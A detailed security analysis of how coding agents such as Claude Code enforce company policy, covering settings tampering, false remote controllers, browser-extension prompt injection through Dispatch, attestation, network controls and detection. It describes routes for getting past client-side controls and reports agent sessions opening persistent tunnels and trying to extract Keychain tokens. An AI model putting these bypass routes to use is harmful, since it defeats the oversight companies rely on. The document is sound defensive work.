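| First launch, with no stored copy | Waits up to five seconds if the developer is signing in, then opens the session; otherwise opens it at once | Runs without server-managed settings and warns the user in interactive sessions |
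| Later launch, with a stored copy | Applies most of the stored copy at once | Continues with the stored copy and warns the user in interactive sessions |
| The organisation demands fresh settings | Keeps the session closed | Exits |

A first launch therefore fails open by default. This is less serious if the laptop is completely offline, because the client can't reach Anthropic's models either. The risk is greater when only the settings request is slow or fails, since the agent can then work without the company's restrictions.

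On a later launch, the client falls back to the last policy it received. If the company has banned a tool since then, the agent can use it anyway, but the older restrictions still apply.

The requirement to fetch fresh settings is itself one of the settings, so the client can enforce it only after one successful download. The client then stores the requirement and applies it at every start. To cover the first launch, an administrator has to put the requirement on the laptop another way. The client exempts the sign-in commands, because otherwise a developer whose login had expired could never renew it.

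Even this option is strict only at startup. If an hourly refresh fails, the session continues under the policy it already has, and a session that doesn't download settings starts without waiting for them. With this option on, a fault in Anthropic's settings service can also prevent a whole company from starting the client.

Anthropic can now also impose its own requirement on Team and Enterprise logins stored on a machine. A session then can't start if the sign-in has expired, or if the client has neither the current settings nor a recent copy.

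The same choice comes up when the client receives a policy but can't interpret part of it. According to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*, VS Code doesn't apply a policy value that contains a syntax error, so a typing mistake can remove a restriction. Claude Code is stricter. Anthropic explains that since version 2.1.282, Claude Code usually assumes the restrictive value if a setting has only one such value and the client can't read what the administrator wrote. If it can't read a list of forbidden actions, it also ignores the list of allowed actions beside it, so the permissions never apply without their limits.

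Anthropic makes an exception for the setting that stops the client when its sandbox can't run. The client ignores an unreadable value for this setting, so that one mistake doesn't stop every session in the company.

### Values the client won't take from its own copy

A policy can contain a proxy address, extra certificate authorities, the address of the model server and login credentials. These values make redirection possible. The client keeps its copy of the policy in the developer's account, where other programs can often change it.

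Before version 2.1.198, the client applied proxy and certificate authority settings from its stored copy of the policy as soon as it started. If malware had changed those settings to the attacker's, the client would have requested a fresh policy through the attacker's proxy. Because the client trusted the attacker's certificate authority, the proxy could have posed as Anthropic's server and returned the same altered policy. The client would then have saved that policy and repeated the process at the next launch, so downloading a fresh policy would not have removed the attacker's settings.

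The client now uses these values only after the server has confirmed the policy for that session. It requests the policy without using them, and if the server's reply contains them, the client uses them for the rest of the session. An altered proxy address in the copy can no longer affect the request that would replace it.

Credentials need the same treatment even if nobody redirects the connection. If the stored copy could supply a login, the client might contact Anthropic's real server as a member of the attacker's organisation. It would then receive that organisation's genuine policy from a server with the correct address and certificate.

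The client also withholds values that change which folder it reads its configuration from. If the stored policy provides remote MCP servers, the client doesn't connect to them until it has confirmed the policy through a download.

Withholding can also help when an administrator makes a mistake, such as sending out the wrong proxy address. Clients that used the address immediately might be unable to download the correction. A client that withholds the address can fetch the new policy after a restart, provided the company's network offers another way to reach Anthropic.

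This protection covers only the stored copy. The download still uses a proxy or certificate authority set in the developer's environment, or a proxy set in the developer's own settings or in the settings a company places on the device. Some companies can reach Anthropic only through a proxy, and they need another source for it on a first launch, when there is no stored copy. But an attacker who can edit the stored copy can usually also edit the developer's other settings to redirect the download. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* acknowledges that intercepted traffic or disabled certificate checks can change the settings a client receives.

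Withholding is therefore most useful against someone who can change that one file and little else, such as an attacker who has misled the agent with planted text. Anthropic has since added other protections for the file. On 30 October 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude's file tools began to ask before editing it. The next day, Anthropic added the verification of stored copies described earlier. As late as September, an edited copy still took effect at startup, except for the withheld values, and remained in force until the next download replaced it.

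Policies can contain shell commands, so someone who substitutes a false policy could run programs on the developer's machine as well as remove restrictions, without using the model or Remote Control. Claude Code used to ask the developer to approve any policy that ran commands or changed the proxy, and exited if the developer refused. Since 31 October, it no longer asks when the policy comes from Anthropic's servers under a Team or Enterprise login.

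The approval request was probably a weak defence, because an employee who must either accept the employer's policy or stop using the tool will usually accept. But the request listed the values the policy would set, so a careful developer could notice an unfamiliar proxy.

### What Anthropic says these settings can do

Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On an unmanaged device, a developer can bypass them without administrator rights. According to the September documentation, a modified client can ignore any client-side control, a version older than the feature doesn't fetch the policy, and an account outside the organisation doesn't receive it. Anthropic can't prevent these bypasses with a new release, because developers don't have to install it.

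Anthropic is less careful in its sales guide for companies moving to the Enterprise plan, which promises settings that "enforce" policies "on every client" without device management. An administrator who read only this guide might expect the policies to stop a developer who wanted to bypass them.

Google makes a stronger claim for Gemini CLI, its terminal coding agent. *Enterprise Admin Controls* says that rules set in Google's management console "cannot be overridden by users locally". Google prefers these rules to settings stored on the device, which a user with enough privileges can change. Anthropic instead recommends settings on a managed device, which it considers more secure.

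Google seems to be concerned about a local administrator who edits a file, and Anthropic about an ordinary user who can't edit a protected file but can avoid a download. Google's claim may well be true of Gemini CLI as Google supplies it, but it can't be true of a modified copy unless Google's servers reject requests from that copy.

Server-managed settings are still useful, for the same reasons as other client-side checks. An unaltered client applies the company's rules regardless of any instructions an attacker plants for the model, and the rules also keep a hurried developer from turning off permission requests.

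### Settings that the operating system protects

Endpoint-managed settings contain the same kinds of rules, but the company places them on the device through the operating system or device management software. On Windows, they can go in a part of the registry, the system's configuration database, that only administrators can write to, according to Anthropic. On Macs, they can go in managed preferences. A company can also put them in a file in a system folder. The operating system blocks developers without administrator rights from changing the policy. The policy can also be in place before the client first starts, so the client doesn't have to wait for a download.

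The operating system protects the text of the policy, but the client still has to read and enforce it. If a modified client ignores a rule against opening password files, the operating system will let it open them, because the developer's account is allowed to read them. Anthropic points out that managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who calls the model from another tool. A company that wants to block other programs has to do so separately, through the operating system.

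Many developers are administrators on their own laptops and can edit the policy directly. Device management software can restore the original at scheduled intervals, so an edit may not last long.

The client runs under the developer's account, so that account must be able to read the policy file but not change it. If an administrator makes the file unreadable to that account and no other managed policy is present, Claude Code starts without a managed policy. If the client can read the file but the file is invalid, the client refuses to start.

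According to NIST's *CVE-2026-35603 Detail*, Claude Code versions before 2.1.75 on Windows read the managed settings from a location where ordinary users could create folders, and didn't check who owned the folder or who could write to it. If the company hadn't already created the folder, any user of a shared computer could create it and add a malicious policy, which Claude Code would then load for everyone else who started it there. The severity score was 5.4 out of 10, since the attack needed a shared machine and a victim who started the client afterwards. Unlike the reports that Chen dismisses, this flaw crossed a security boundary, because it let one user influence another user's agent.

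If a company uses both kinds of settings, the client by default applies the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the others. Server-managed settings rank first. A company with a detailed policy on its laptops could therefore add one rule in Anthropic's console and lose most of the laptop policy, with no warning beyond a line on the client's status screen. Before the October change, an edited copy of the server's policy could presumably have displaced the protected policy in the same way until the next download. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can set the client to combine the sources instead.

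Some companies need both server-managed and endpoint-managed settings. A session that runs in Anthropic's cloud can't read a policy stored on a laptop, so its rules have to come from the server. On the laptop, endpoint-managed settings can require developers to sign in to the company's own organisation. Server-managed settings are poorly suited to this because a developer who signs in elsewhere never receives them.

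## What enforcement on the vendor's server would change

The vendor's server enforces some rules itself, so they hold even if the client has been modified. It can enforce a rule whenever the client has to request something from the vendor, such as a connection to the relay or a reply from the model.

### What servers already refuse

On Team and Enterprise plans, Remote Control stays off until an Owner turns it on for the organisation. To register a session, a client must present the developer's login, which lets the server look up the organisation's setting. If an Enterprise organisation manages access with custom roles, the developer's roles must also include permission for Remote Control. These rules stop an employee, or a thief using the employee's account, from opening a session through the relay when the company forbids it. They don't cover a personal account on the same laptop or a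 client that connects to another server.

Anthropic calls the Remote Control switch a server-side setting but mostly describes how the client checks a downloaded copy of it, so it is unclear whether the relay would reject a modified client that skipped the check. If the client can't download the organisation's policy and has no saved copy, it leaves Remote Control off. By contrast, if the client can't download server-managed settings on first launch, it continues without them.

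The short-lived credentials for Remote Control let the server limit requests by purpose and time. Developers can also create a long-lived token that permits only model requests. Someone who steals that token can use the model at the owner's expense, but the server won't let them open a Remote Control session with it.

Trusted Devices adds a check on the phone, browser or desktop app used to control a session. It is in beta and off by default. Once an Owner turns it on, the server lets a member view or steer a session only if the device is enrolled and the member signed in within the last 18 hours. Once the 18 hours pass, the member can renew the sign-in with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey. The device does the biometric check itself, and Anthropic receives no biometric data.

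This mainly stops a thief who has copied a signed-in session from someone's browser, because the thief's computer isn't enrolled and Anthropic offers enrolment only shortly after a full sign-in. A thief who can complete a full sign-in, including any second step the company requires, could presumably enrol their own device. Sessions that are already running when a company adopts the scheme continue without the requirement until they end, so an Owner who turns it on in response to a theft would have to end those sessions separately.

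Companies can also run their own server between their developers and the model. Anthropic supplies one, called the Claude apps gateway. Developers sign in with their work accounts and receive a token that lasts an hour by default. The gateway holds the credential for the model provider, so developers never have it. It checks each developer's group and returns an error if they request a model the group may not use, even if they have modified their client. An employee who leaves the company loses access within the hour, whatever is installed on their laptop.

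The gateway also sends out rules that it doesn't enforce itself, and in one documented case such a rule fails without warning. A company can set a list of permitted models and a list of permitted network destinations. On laptops where the administrator has deployed other managed settings and developers use only Claude Desktop, sessions ignore the list of destinations unless the administrator has turned on an extra option. The gateway still rejects forbidden models, because requests to models have to pass through it.

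A gateway token identifies the developer who signed in, not the program using it. Anthropic warns companies that any program can label its requests as coming from Claude Code. The gateway can therefore control which models each developer may use, but it can't check whether the client is genuine or who is giving it instructions.

### A false controller on an employee's laptop

Suppose an attacker has gained access to an employee's laptop and started a copy of Claude Code that takes its instructions from the attacker's server. The program is unmodified and signed in to the employee's account. The attacker wants any passwords that developers have left in the company's source code.

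The false controller sends a message asking for them. The client adds the message to the conversation, which it sends to Anthropic, and the model replies with a request to search the project. The client asks the controller for permission, receives it, and runs the search. The results go to the attacker and, as part of the next model request, to Anthropic.

The example assumes that the client still gets its model replies from Anthropic under the employee's login. The April findings support this assumption, though Holmwood doesn't state it outright. In those findings, the false server received account details and the model's replies from the client and did not have to supply a model.

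Anthropic's relay receives nothing in this attack. The model server receives the whole conversation, but the attacker's message looks like any other user message, and the permission request and its answer pass only between the client and the attacker. Anthropic might notice suspicious content, such as a request to search the code for passwords, but developers have good reasons to run the same search, for instance before they publish their code.

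Three changes on the server might help. Two are based on published standards, but Anthropic does not describe any of the three as a feature for this purpose.

### Tying model requests to a remote session

One proposal is for the vendor to answer model requests from a remotely controlled client only if the vendor's relay has a matching session. The relay would issue an identifier when the client registers, and the client would attach that identifier to every model request. Before answering, the model server would check that the session exists, that it belongs to the same account, and that the latest message came through the relay.

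The false controller's client has no session with the relay, so the server would reject its first model request and the agent would never search for anything.

Checking for a record at the relay works only if the client reports that somebody is controlling it remotely. The server has to answer requests from ordinary local sessions, which have no relay record because the developer types at the keyboard. An attacker can therefore avoid the check by modifying the client to report its session as local. The attacker could also leave the client unmodified and have a small program start a local session and feed it prompts, which is roughly what the Nx malware did in 2025.

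To close this gap, the server would have to reject any message that hadn't come through the relay, and developers could no longer type to an agent on their own machine. Requiring every session to register wouldn't be enough, because the attacker has the employee's login and could register too.

### Tying the login to the laptop

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an internet standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a way to prevent this. The client creates a pair of keys, and the server ties the token to the public key. The client must then prove with each request that it holds the private key, which a thief who copies only the token can't do.

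The standard dates from September 2023, and services already use it. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the social network Bluesky requires it for every authorised request, and a security profile for open banking accepts it as one of two methods. WorkOS also says the Model Context Protocol recommends tokens of this general kind. Using such tokens for a coding agent's model requests would be new, at least for Claude Code. Anthropic gives the developer's laptop its own credential under Trusted Devices, but describes it only in connection with Remote Control.

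Device-bound tokens would have been a good defence against the redirection that Backslash Security tested in July. The stranger's server would have received the token without the key needed to use it. Forwarding the whole request to Anthropic wouldn't have worked either, because the signature covers the address the client was contacting, which was the stranger's.

Signed requests do not stop the false controller, because its client runs on the employee's own laptop and can use the right key to sign each request correctly. The IETF standard lists untrusted code in the client's environment among its security considerations. Storing the key in a security chip would stop the attacker from copying it, but a program on the laptop could still ask the chip for signatures. The attacker would at least have to stay on the laptop, and couldn't keep using the employee's login from somewhere else once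 the company removed them.

### Checking what software the laptop runs

Attestation would give the server evidence about the program as well as the person using it. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides the work among three parties. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. In one of its examples, a bank's system does business with another system only if the other is known to be in a good state.

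For a coding agent, the laptop would be the attester and the vendor's model server would be the relying party. The verifier could be a separate service run by the vendor or by the company that owns the laptop. A key protected by the laptop's hardware would sign the evidence, so an ordinary program couldn't forge it.

The architecture has been published, but its use for coding agents is a proposal, and the defences that exist today are weaker. In January 2026, VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reported that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against programs that posed as Claude Code. The source code that became public in March showed one such defence, in which the client adds a computed value to its requests and Anthropic's server checks it. This makes impersonation harder, but the client computes the value in software on the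 customer's machine, where a determined person can study the method.

Real attestation would block a modified client or a different program that used the employee's login. It might still let the false controller through, because the client in the example is Anthropic's own unmodified program, so its attestation evidence would be valid and the server would respond.

The vendor's server can catch the attack only if the evidence includes information about the controller. The IETF's July 2026 draft *SEAT Use Cases* lists firmware, the operating system, application code and the configuration of security features as things that evidence can cover. The identity of the server that gives a program its instructions is a different kind of fact. The vendor could have the client report it, for example by sending the public key that the controller presented when they connected. The vendor's server could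 rely on this report only because attestation would have shown that the client was unmodified. The attacker's key would not match the relay's, and the vendor's server would refuse the request.

The table shows how a model server would respond to five versions of the attack. The last column applies if this extended form of attestation is in use and the company has told the verifier which laptops are its own.

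| What the attacker does | Requests tied to a relay session | Login tied to the laptop's key | Attestation that covers the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers an unmodified client over the remote-control channel | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Modifies the client so that it describes its session as local | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Has a program feed prompts to an unmodified local session | Answers | Answers | Answers |
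| Copies the employee's login token to another computer | Answers if the session claims to be local | Refuses | Refuses |
| Uses another company's model | Receives no request | Receives no request | Receives no request |

A vendor that adopted all three designs would still miss the third and fifth versions. In the third, the client is genuine, the laptop is the right one, and no remote controller is connected to the client. The attacker's server sends prompts to the attacker's own program, which passes them to the client. Developers' legitimate scripts use coding agents in the same way, so the vendor couldn't ban this without breaking ordinary automation.

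The fifth needs even less effort. The attacker installs a different agent and pays for the model themselves, or runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Anthropic then has no part in the attack and no way of knowing about it.

### What withholding the model achieves

All these designs are limited by where the vendor's server sits. The false controller's instructions go straight from the attacker's machine to the laptop, and the commands run there, so neither passes through the vendor's server. The server can stop supplying the model's replies, but it can't intercept an instruction or halt a command that has already started.

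How much server-side enforcement matters depends on what other access the attacker has. An attacker with malware on the laptop would lose the coding agent's help but keep their other access to the machine.

However, if the attacker got in through prompt injection and has only the agent, a quick refusal by the server could end the attack, because the client has no new actions to carry out without model replies. The refusal has to come before the agent runs a command that gives the attacker another way in. In 0DIN's demonstration, a single command was enough.

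The vendor has much more control when the agent works on the vendor's machines. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. Claude's commands run in a temporary sandbox on servers that Anthropic manages, and all traffic out of the sandbox goes through a proxy that the sandbox can't change or avoid. If a command tries to send a file to an unlisted destination, Anthropic can block the transfer. An organisation can also require a trusted device for every cloud session.

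The vendor loses some of this control when a cloud session needs something from the user's computer. The request then goes through the Claude Desktop app, which gives access only to folders the user has connected. This limit again depends partly on a program the vendor doesn't control. But an attacker who has compromised only the cloud session can't change the app, so the limit still protects the rest of the computer.

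### Hostile instructions through the genuine service

In the attacks described so far, the attacker avoided the vendor's relay, but on 4 November 2026 Forever Security published an attack that went through Anthropic's real service from start to finish.

The attack used Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* warns that instructions from the phone can cause real actions on the computer, and that users should trust every app and service in the chain. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* explains that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on Claude's website, so the browser was part of that chain too, even though Anthropic presented Dispatch as a link between the phone and desktop apps.

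Some browser extensions can run scripts on the websites their users visit, and Weizman's test used a script of this kind on Claude's website. The script opened Dispatch and sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognise the package, so the script sent a reassuring reply that appeared to come from the user, and Claude installed it.

Claude also asked for permission, but the request appeared on the web page the script controlled. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. The package then opened the Calculator app to show that it could run programs, and it could just as easily have installed a backdoor.

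The evidence for this is good, because Forever Security published a video of the test and says that Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May, though Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. Other parts of the report are less certain. The browser and Claude Desktop were on the same computer in the test. Weizman says, without a published test of either claim, that the extension could also reach a second computer signed in to the same account and that Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack. The claim about Remote Control is plausible, since Anthropic lets users steer sessions and answer permission requests from a browser.

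Neither an approved-host list nor any of the three designs above would help here. The client is genuine, it connects to the right server, and the session is properly registered. The browser holds a valid login, and even if that login were tied to a key on the device, the browser would normally sign the script's requests along with the user's. Weizman explains that a signed-in web session is "not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command".

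Trusted Devices would stop a browser that the user had never enrolled. But the server would probably accept instructions from a malicious extension in an enrolled browser if the user had signed in that morning. Anthropic says the scheme covers Remote Control and Cowork's access to the computer, but doesn't mention Dispatch by name.

The organisation's switches don't help if the employee uses a personal account. Forever Security reports finding personal Claude accounts on its customers' work computers, with Dispatch set to work across devices. An extension on an employee's home computer might then reach their employer's source code. A company can deal with this on the work laptop by requiring the client to sign in to its own organisation.

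Anthropic could have fixed the problem in Dispatch fairly simply by having its server accept instructions only from the phone and desktop apps. Few users would have noticed, because the website had no link to the feature. The same rule would stop people from using Remote Control in a browser, which is one of its advertised benefits.

Another proposed remedy is to move approvals off the web page. Before the client runs a risky command, the server could require a fingerprint or passkey check, which a script can't complete by clicking a button. The phone or desktop app would have to show the command, because a malicious page could display something harmless while the user approves the risky command. These checks would work best if they were rare. Anthropic found that people pay less attention to each approval request as requests become more frequent.

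Anthropic seems to have chosen to drop Dispatch. According to the researchers, it told them on 13 October that it planned to retire the feature by about the end of the month. The attack still worked in early November. According to the help page at that time, Dispatch was closed to new users, but existing users on some plans could keep it "for now".

### What the vendor would need to know and control

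Each of these checks gives the vendor more information. Anthropic already stores transcripts of Remote Control sessions, and it doesn't offer Remote Control to organisations that have arranged for it to retain no data. If an organisation requires Trusted Devices, its users can't opt out of telemetry and still use Remote Control. Tying model requests to relay sessions would also mean comparing what a user sent from the phone with what the laptop sent to the model.

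Collecting more transcripts wouldn't necessarily expose a false controller. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let companies retrieve transcripts of local Claude Code sessions. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) points out that the transcripts leave out local configuration and any use of other companies' models. The article promotes Token Security, which sells a product to fill that gap, but the omission matters here because the evidence of redirection would be in the configuration. The transcript would show the attacker's message as an ordinary prompt.

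Attestation raises a larger privacy problem, because the evidence describes the user's computer. The IETF's *RATS Privacy Framework*, a May 2026 draft, considers a verifier or relying party that uses attestation to extract sensitive data from a device. A vendor could reduce the risk by having a separate verifier examine the evidence and report only whether the computer passed.

Users may also disagree with the vendor about what counts as a security measure. *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July China accused the program of spying on businesses and tracking users' locations. Anthropic answered that this was necessary for security. Both descriptions can fit the same data, because a sudden login from another country is a common sign of account theft, and a server can detect it only if it keeps some record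 of where people sign in.

Most coding agents already need a connection to reach the model, so enforcement on the vendor's server would take away little offline use. The greater problem is that each new check adds a service that can fail. If a developer has signed in through the Claude apps gateway and the gateway doesn't respond, the client exits after about ten seconds, even if the model provider is working normally. An attestation verifier could fail in the same way. Developers who run a model on their own laptops would lose the most, because if the client had to pass the vendor's checks before starting, they would need a connection just for those checks.

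Server enforcement has already affected tools from other developers. Many people had been using their Claude subscriptions through programs such as OpenCode and Cline. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic's servers began to reject those logins because, according to the error message, the credential was authorised only for Claude Code. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post by a developer who kept OpenCode as a backup, complains that there was no notice and no way to migrate. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and that the company then began reversing the bans.

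Anthropic has a reasonable case for the restriction. It says that a subscription's included usage "is designed to support ordinary use of native Anthropic applications". Another program can pass a software check for a while by imitating Claude Code, but it couldn't produce hardware-backed evidence that it was Claude Code. If Anthropic required that evidence, it would decide which agents could use its subscriptions, and a safer or more private alternative would need its permission.

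A company can reduce its dependence on the vendor by running the gateway itself. It then controls the logins and the list of models, and can avoid sending its telemetry to Anthropic. But its developers lose Remote Control, and automated jobs can't sign in because a person must approve each sign-in in a browser.

The company also becomes responsible for a server that attackers would want to control. Anthropic warns that a trusted gateway can send settings that run commands on developers' machines. For this reason, the client normally connects only to a gateway with a private network address, and it stores the gateway's certificate on the first connection. It checks the gateway's certificate against the stored one when it renews the sign-in or downloads settings, but skips this check if the traffic goes through a proxy. An attacker who took over the gateway would pass both the address and certificate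 checks and could run commands on every laptop signed in to it.

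## Controls in the operating system and the company network

The vendor's server can stop supplying the model, but it can't block instructions sent directly from an attacker's machine to a laptop. The laptop's operating system and the company's network are both on that path, and both enforce their rules without relying on the client.

### Which programs may run

Application control lets only approved programs start. Windows includes two kinds, App Control for Business and AppLocker. Both can recognise a program by its signing certificate, its location on the disk, or its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Microsoft designed App Control as a security feature. It doesn't consider AppLocker one, although AppLocker helps keep employees from running unapproved software.

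The Windows kernel enforces App Control, so an attacker can't remove the check by editing the client. An administrator can normally change the policy, but if the company signs it, a change also requires access to the company's signing process. Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect App Control for Business against tampering* explains that if malware running as an administrator alters a signed policy, the computer crashes or fails to start. This protection requires Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer.

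Application control works well against an altered client, because its hash and signature no longer match. A rule based on the hash allows only one exact release, and Anthropic sometimes publishes more than one a day. A rule based on Anthropic's signature allows every release, including those that predate the approved-host list. App Control can also check the version number, so a company could block the old releases.

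Rules like these don't stop an attacker who starts the genuine client with harmful settings. Santa, an application control program for Macs, can also check how a program starts, including its arguments, its environment variables and the program that launched it, according to North Pole Security's *Execution Rules*. A company could allow the agent to start only from an approved terminal, or require a fingerprint first.

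Even these rules can't check settings that the client reads from a file after it starts, and Anthropic lets users put proxy and certificate settings in such files. Old versions of Santa also don't evaluate rules that need newer features, so a strict rule could have no effect on some of a company's Macs.

Another gap is that Santa ignores scripts, because, according to North Pole Security, many applications generate temporary ones that nobody could approve in advance. Santa would probably not have blocked the altered Claude Code extension, since its code ran inside an approved editor. Microsoft defines application control more broadly, to include scripts and software libraries. A rule for libraries might have stopped Armadin's attack on Cowork, in which a genuine Anthropic program loaded a file that Armadin had written.

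Application control still applies to a managed laptop when the developer takes it home, but a contractor's own laptop doesn't have it. For managed machines, Holmwood recommends allowing Claude Code only where people need it, because an attacker can start an installed copy that nobody uses.

### Who may change the route and the trusted certificates

To redirect a client that has an approved-host list, an attacker has to change both where the client's traffic goes and which certificates the client trusts. A company can make some of those changes harder by not giving developers administrator rights on their laptops. Malware running under their accounts then can't normally edit the machine's address table or add a certificate authority for the whole machine.

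Windows users can also add certificate authorities for their own accounts. Microsoft's *Manage Certificate Path Validation*, an old guide for Windows Server 2008 R2, describes a policy that makes Windows ignore these authorities. Only the administrators of the company's Windows network can set this policy. Microsoft warns that it can break applications or lead people to disregard certificates altogether.

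A Windows policy can control which certificate authorities the operating system trusts, but Claude Code also has its own bundled authorities and accepts more through its configuration. A company can set the client's proxy and certificates in endpoint-managed settings, which take precedence over the developer's settings files. An attacker can still run a different program that ignores those settings. Operating system limits therefore protect the machine's shared configuration better than they protect any one program.

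Name lookup also depends on where the laptop is. At home, the laptop normally uses the resolver supplied by the home router instead of the company's. Many companies therefore require a VPN, an encrypted connection that carries the laptop's traffic through the company's network. An unmanaged laptop at home has neither the VPN nor the restrictions on its settings.

A proxy that inspects encrypted traffic can look up the server's name itself and check the server's certificate against its own list of authorities. An attacker's changes to the laptop's address table and trusted certificates then don't affect either step. The company's firewall must also block connections that bypass the proxy, or the attacker can send the client through a different proxy.

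### Checking the address as well as the name

Some companies filter traffic without decrypting it. A network gateway that all outgoing traffic passes through can read the server name that a program normally sends when it opens an encrypted connection. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a gateway. According to AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall*, its allowlists by default check only this name, not the server's address.

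A gateway that checks only a connection's stated hostname leaves the same gap as an approved-host list in the client. It will let through a connection with the hostname relay.vendor.example that goes to the attacker's machine at 198.51.100.7.

A newer option closes much of the gap by checking both. Let n be the stated name, L the allowlist, a the address of the machine at the other end, and R(n) the addresses that AWS's resolver has returned for n. The gateway allows the connection only if

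n ∈ L and a ∈ R(n).

The redirected connection now fails because the resolver that the gateway relies on never returned 198.51.100.7 for relay.vendor.example. Changing the laptop's address table doesn't help the attacker, who would have to change the resolver's answers.

This check doesn't identify the machine. Large hosting companies often put many customers behind one address, so an attacker might rent space at an address that also serves an approved name. The client still has to check the server's certificate.

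A program sends the server's name only after it has opened a basic connection. AWS explains that the laptop is therefore briefly connected to the server before the gateway checks the name. A feature called session holding keeps the connection from reaching the server until the gateway has checked the name.

Administrators can easily leave the gateway more open than they intend. If an allowlist checks only resolved addresses and not stated names, it permits matching traffic but doesn't block the rest. By default, the gateway filters traffic only from the virtual network where the company installed it, so an administrator has to add any other networks.

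Only the company's network administrators can change the rules on its network gateway. The rules apply even to an unmanaged laptop if its traffic passes through the gateway. They apply to a laptop at home only if a VPN carries its traffic to the company.

### Which organisation's accounts may connect

None of these checks stops an attacker who signs the genuine client in to their own account and controls it through the vendor's real relay. Tenant restrictions are meant to stop this. A tenant is one organisation's separate area of a shared service. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how a company's proxy adds a header, a labelled line in a web request, that lists the organisations whose accounts may be used from its network. Anthropic's server then refuses requests from any other organisation's accounts. The check covers the website, the apps,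 API keys and login tokens, so it should also block personal accounts like those Forever Security found on its customers' work computers.

Users can't change the list if the proxy is set up correctly. In its guide for government customers, Anthropic warns that the proxy must replace any list the client sends. If the proxy only adds a second list, ordinary traffic still works, so the mistake is easy to miss, but a client that sends its own list might get past the restriction. Anthropic recommends testing for this by having a client send a list that conflicts with the proxy's.

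Anthropic's government service rejects an empty or badly formed list, so that a faulty proxy causes visible errors. If a request has no list at all, the server applies no restriction, because it can't detect whether the request should have passed through a company's proxy. A developer who works from home without a VPN therefore avoids the restriction.

Anthropic also lets Enterprise customers limit use of their accounts to certain IP addresses. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, the server checks the source address of every authenticated request. The table shows what happens if a company uses both controls and an employee uses a work laptop at home without a VPN.

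| Account | Through the company's proxy | From a home network |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | Allowed | Refused |
| Personal | Refused | Allowed |

The company has to deal with the remaining gap on the laptop, by requiring a VPN or making the client sign in to the company's organisation. The address check may also make Remote Control less useful, since a developer's phone on a train would presumably need to connect through the company's network. Anthropic warns that if a proxy provider uses the same outgoing addresses for several customers, approving those addresses also admits the other customers' traffic.

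The proxy applies tenant restrictions by adding a header to requests, which it must first decrypt. If the vendor built its own key into the client for the remote-control channel, the proxy could no longer decrypt that channel's requests, and the company could not apply tenant restrictions to them.

ChatGPT Enterprise has a similar feature called Workspace Blocking. According to OpenAI, the customer's network adds a list of permitted workspaces, which ChatGPT checks when a user logs in.

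Tenant restrictions do not block a false controller that uses the employee's own company login, because its requests to the model come from an approved account.

### What a defender can detect

Companies also need to detect attacks that get through. Holmwood recommended recording how Claude Code starts and looking for connections to servers that don't belong to Anthropic. This suited the April client, but a redirected client now requests an approved hostname, so the name in the log looks normal. Better clues are an unfamiliar proxy, a newly trusted certificate authority, or an IP address the vendor doesn't use.

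The programs an agent launches can also reveal an attack, but developers ask agents to do many things that intruders do. Elastic, which sells security software, analysed an example from a developer's Mac in July 2026. Elastic's software had recorded the programs that ran, the files they changed and the connections they made.

The machine had been producing alerts for several days. On 20 July, the software flagged a VPN program as malicious, which can easily be a false alarm. The next day, a script contacted an outside analytics service, apparently to retrieve data. On 22 July, alerts about programs launched by AI tools rose sharply.

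On 23 July, Claude Code was running with its permission requests relaxed. Shells it started tried a login page at a temporary web address repeatedly until the page responded, then sent a user name and password and downloaded figures on spending and advertisements. The address belonged to a free tunnel service, which gives a program on someone's laptop a public web address.

The same session started another tunnel through Cloudflare that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet. It also set up background jobs to keep the service and its tunnels running after the session ended. One of these jobs checked every minute whether the public address still worked.

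The agent sent a password to an anonymous address and set up lasting remote access to the laptop, which looks a lot like an intrusion. But a developer who had built a small advertising dashboard and wanted to reach it from elsewhere might ask an agent to do the same things. The login attempts could have been tests of the dashboard. Some status messages were in Cyrillic script, which might make an analyst suspect a foreign attacker, but the developer may have written in that script.

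Elastic didn't decide between these explanations. Its records show what the agent did, but a request by the developer, a prompt injection or a false controller could have produced the same records. To find out which it was, an investigator could ask the developer, or check the prompts in the session's transcript if the company keeps one.

No single detection rule covered the whole sequence, so analysts had to piece the session together from separate alerts about the unusual destinations, the background jobs and a search for running programs. Elastic also had to reconstruct how the session started the Cloudflare tunnel because the monitoring software hadn't captured that program's arguments. A company that plans to look for unusual ways of starting an agent should first confirm that its software records them.

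A coding agent can have a normal reason to read stored passwords. Claude Code retrieves its own login token from the Keychain, where macOS keeps passwords, and this can trigger an alert. In another case Elastic reviewed, a session of Cursor's agent tried to extract the decrypted contents of the Keychain and pick out login tokens for other services, but security software blocked it. Keychain access alone doesn't show whether the agent's behavior is suspicious, so an analyst has to check which passwords or tokens it requested.

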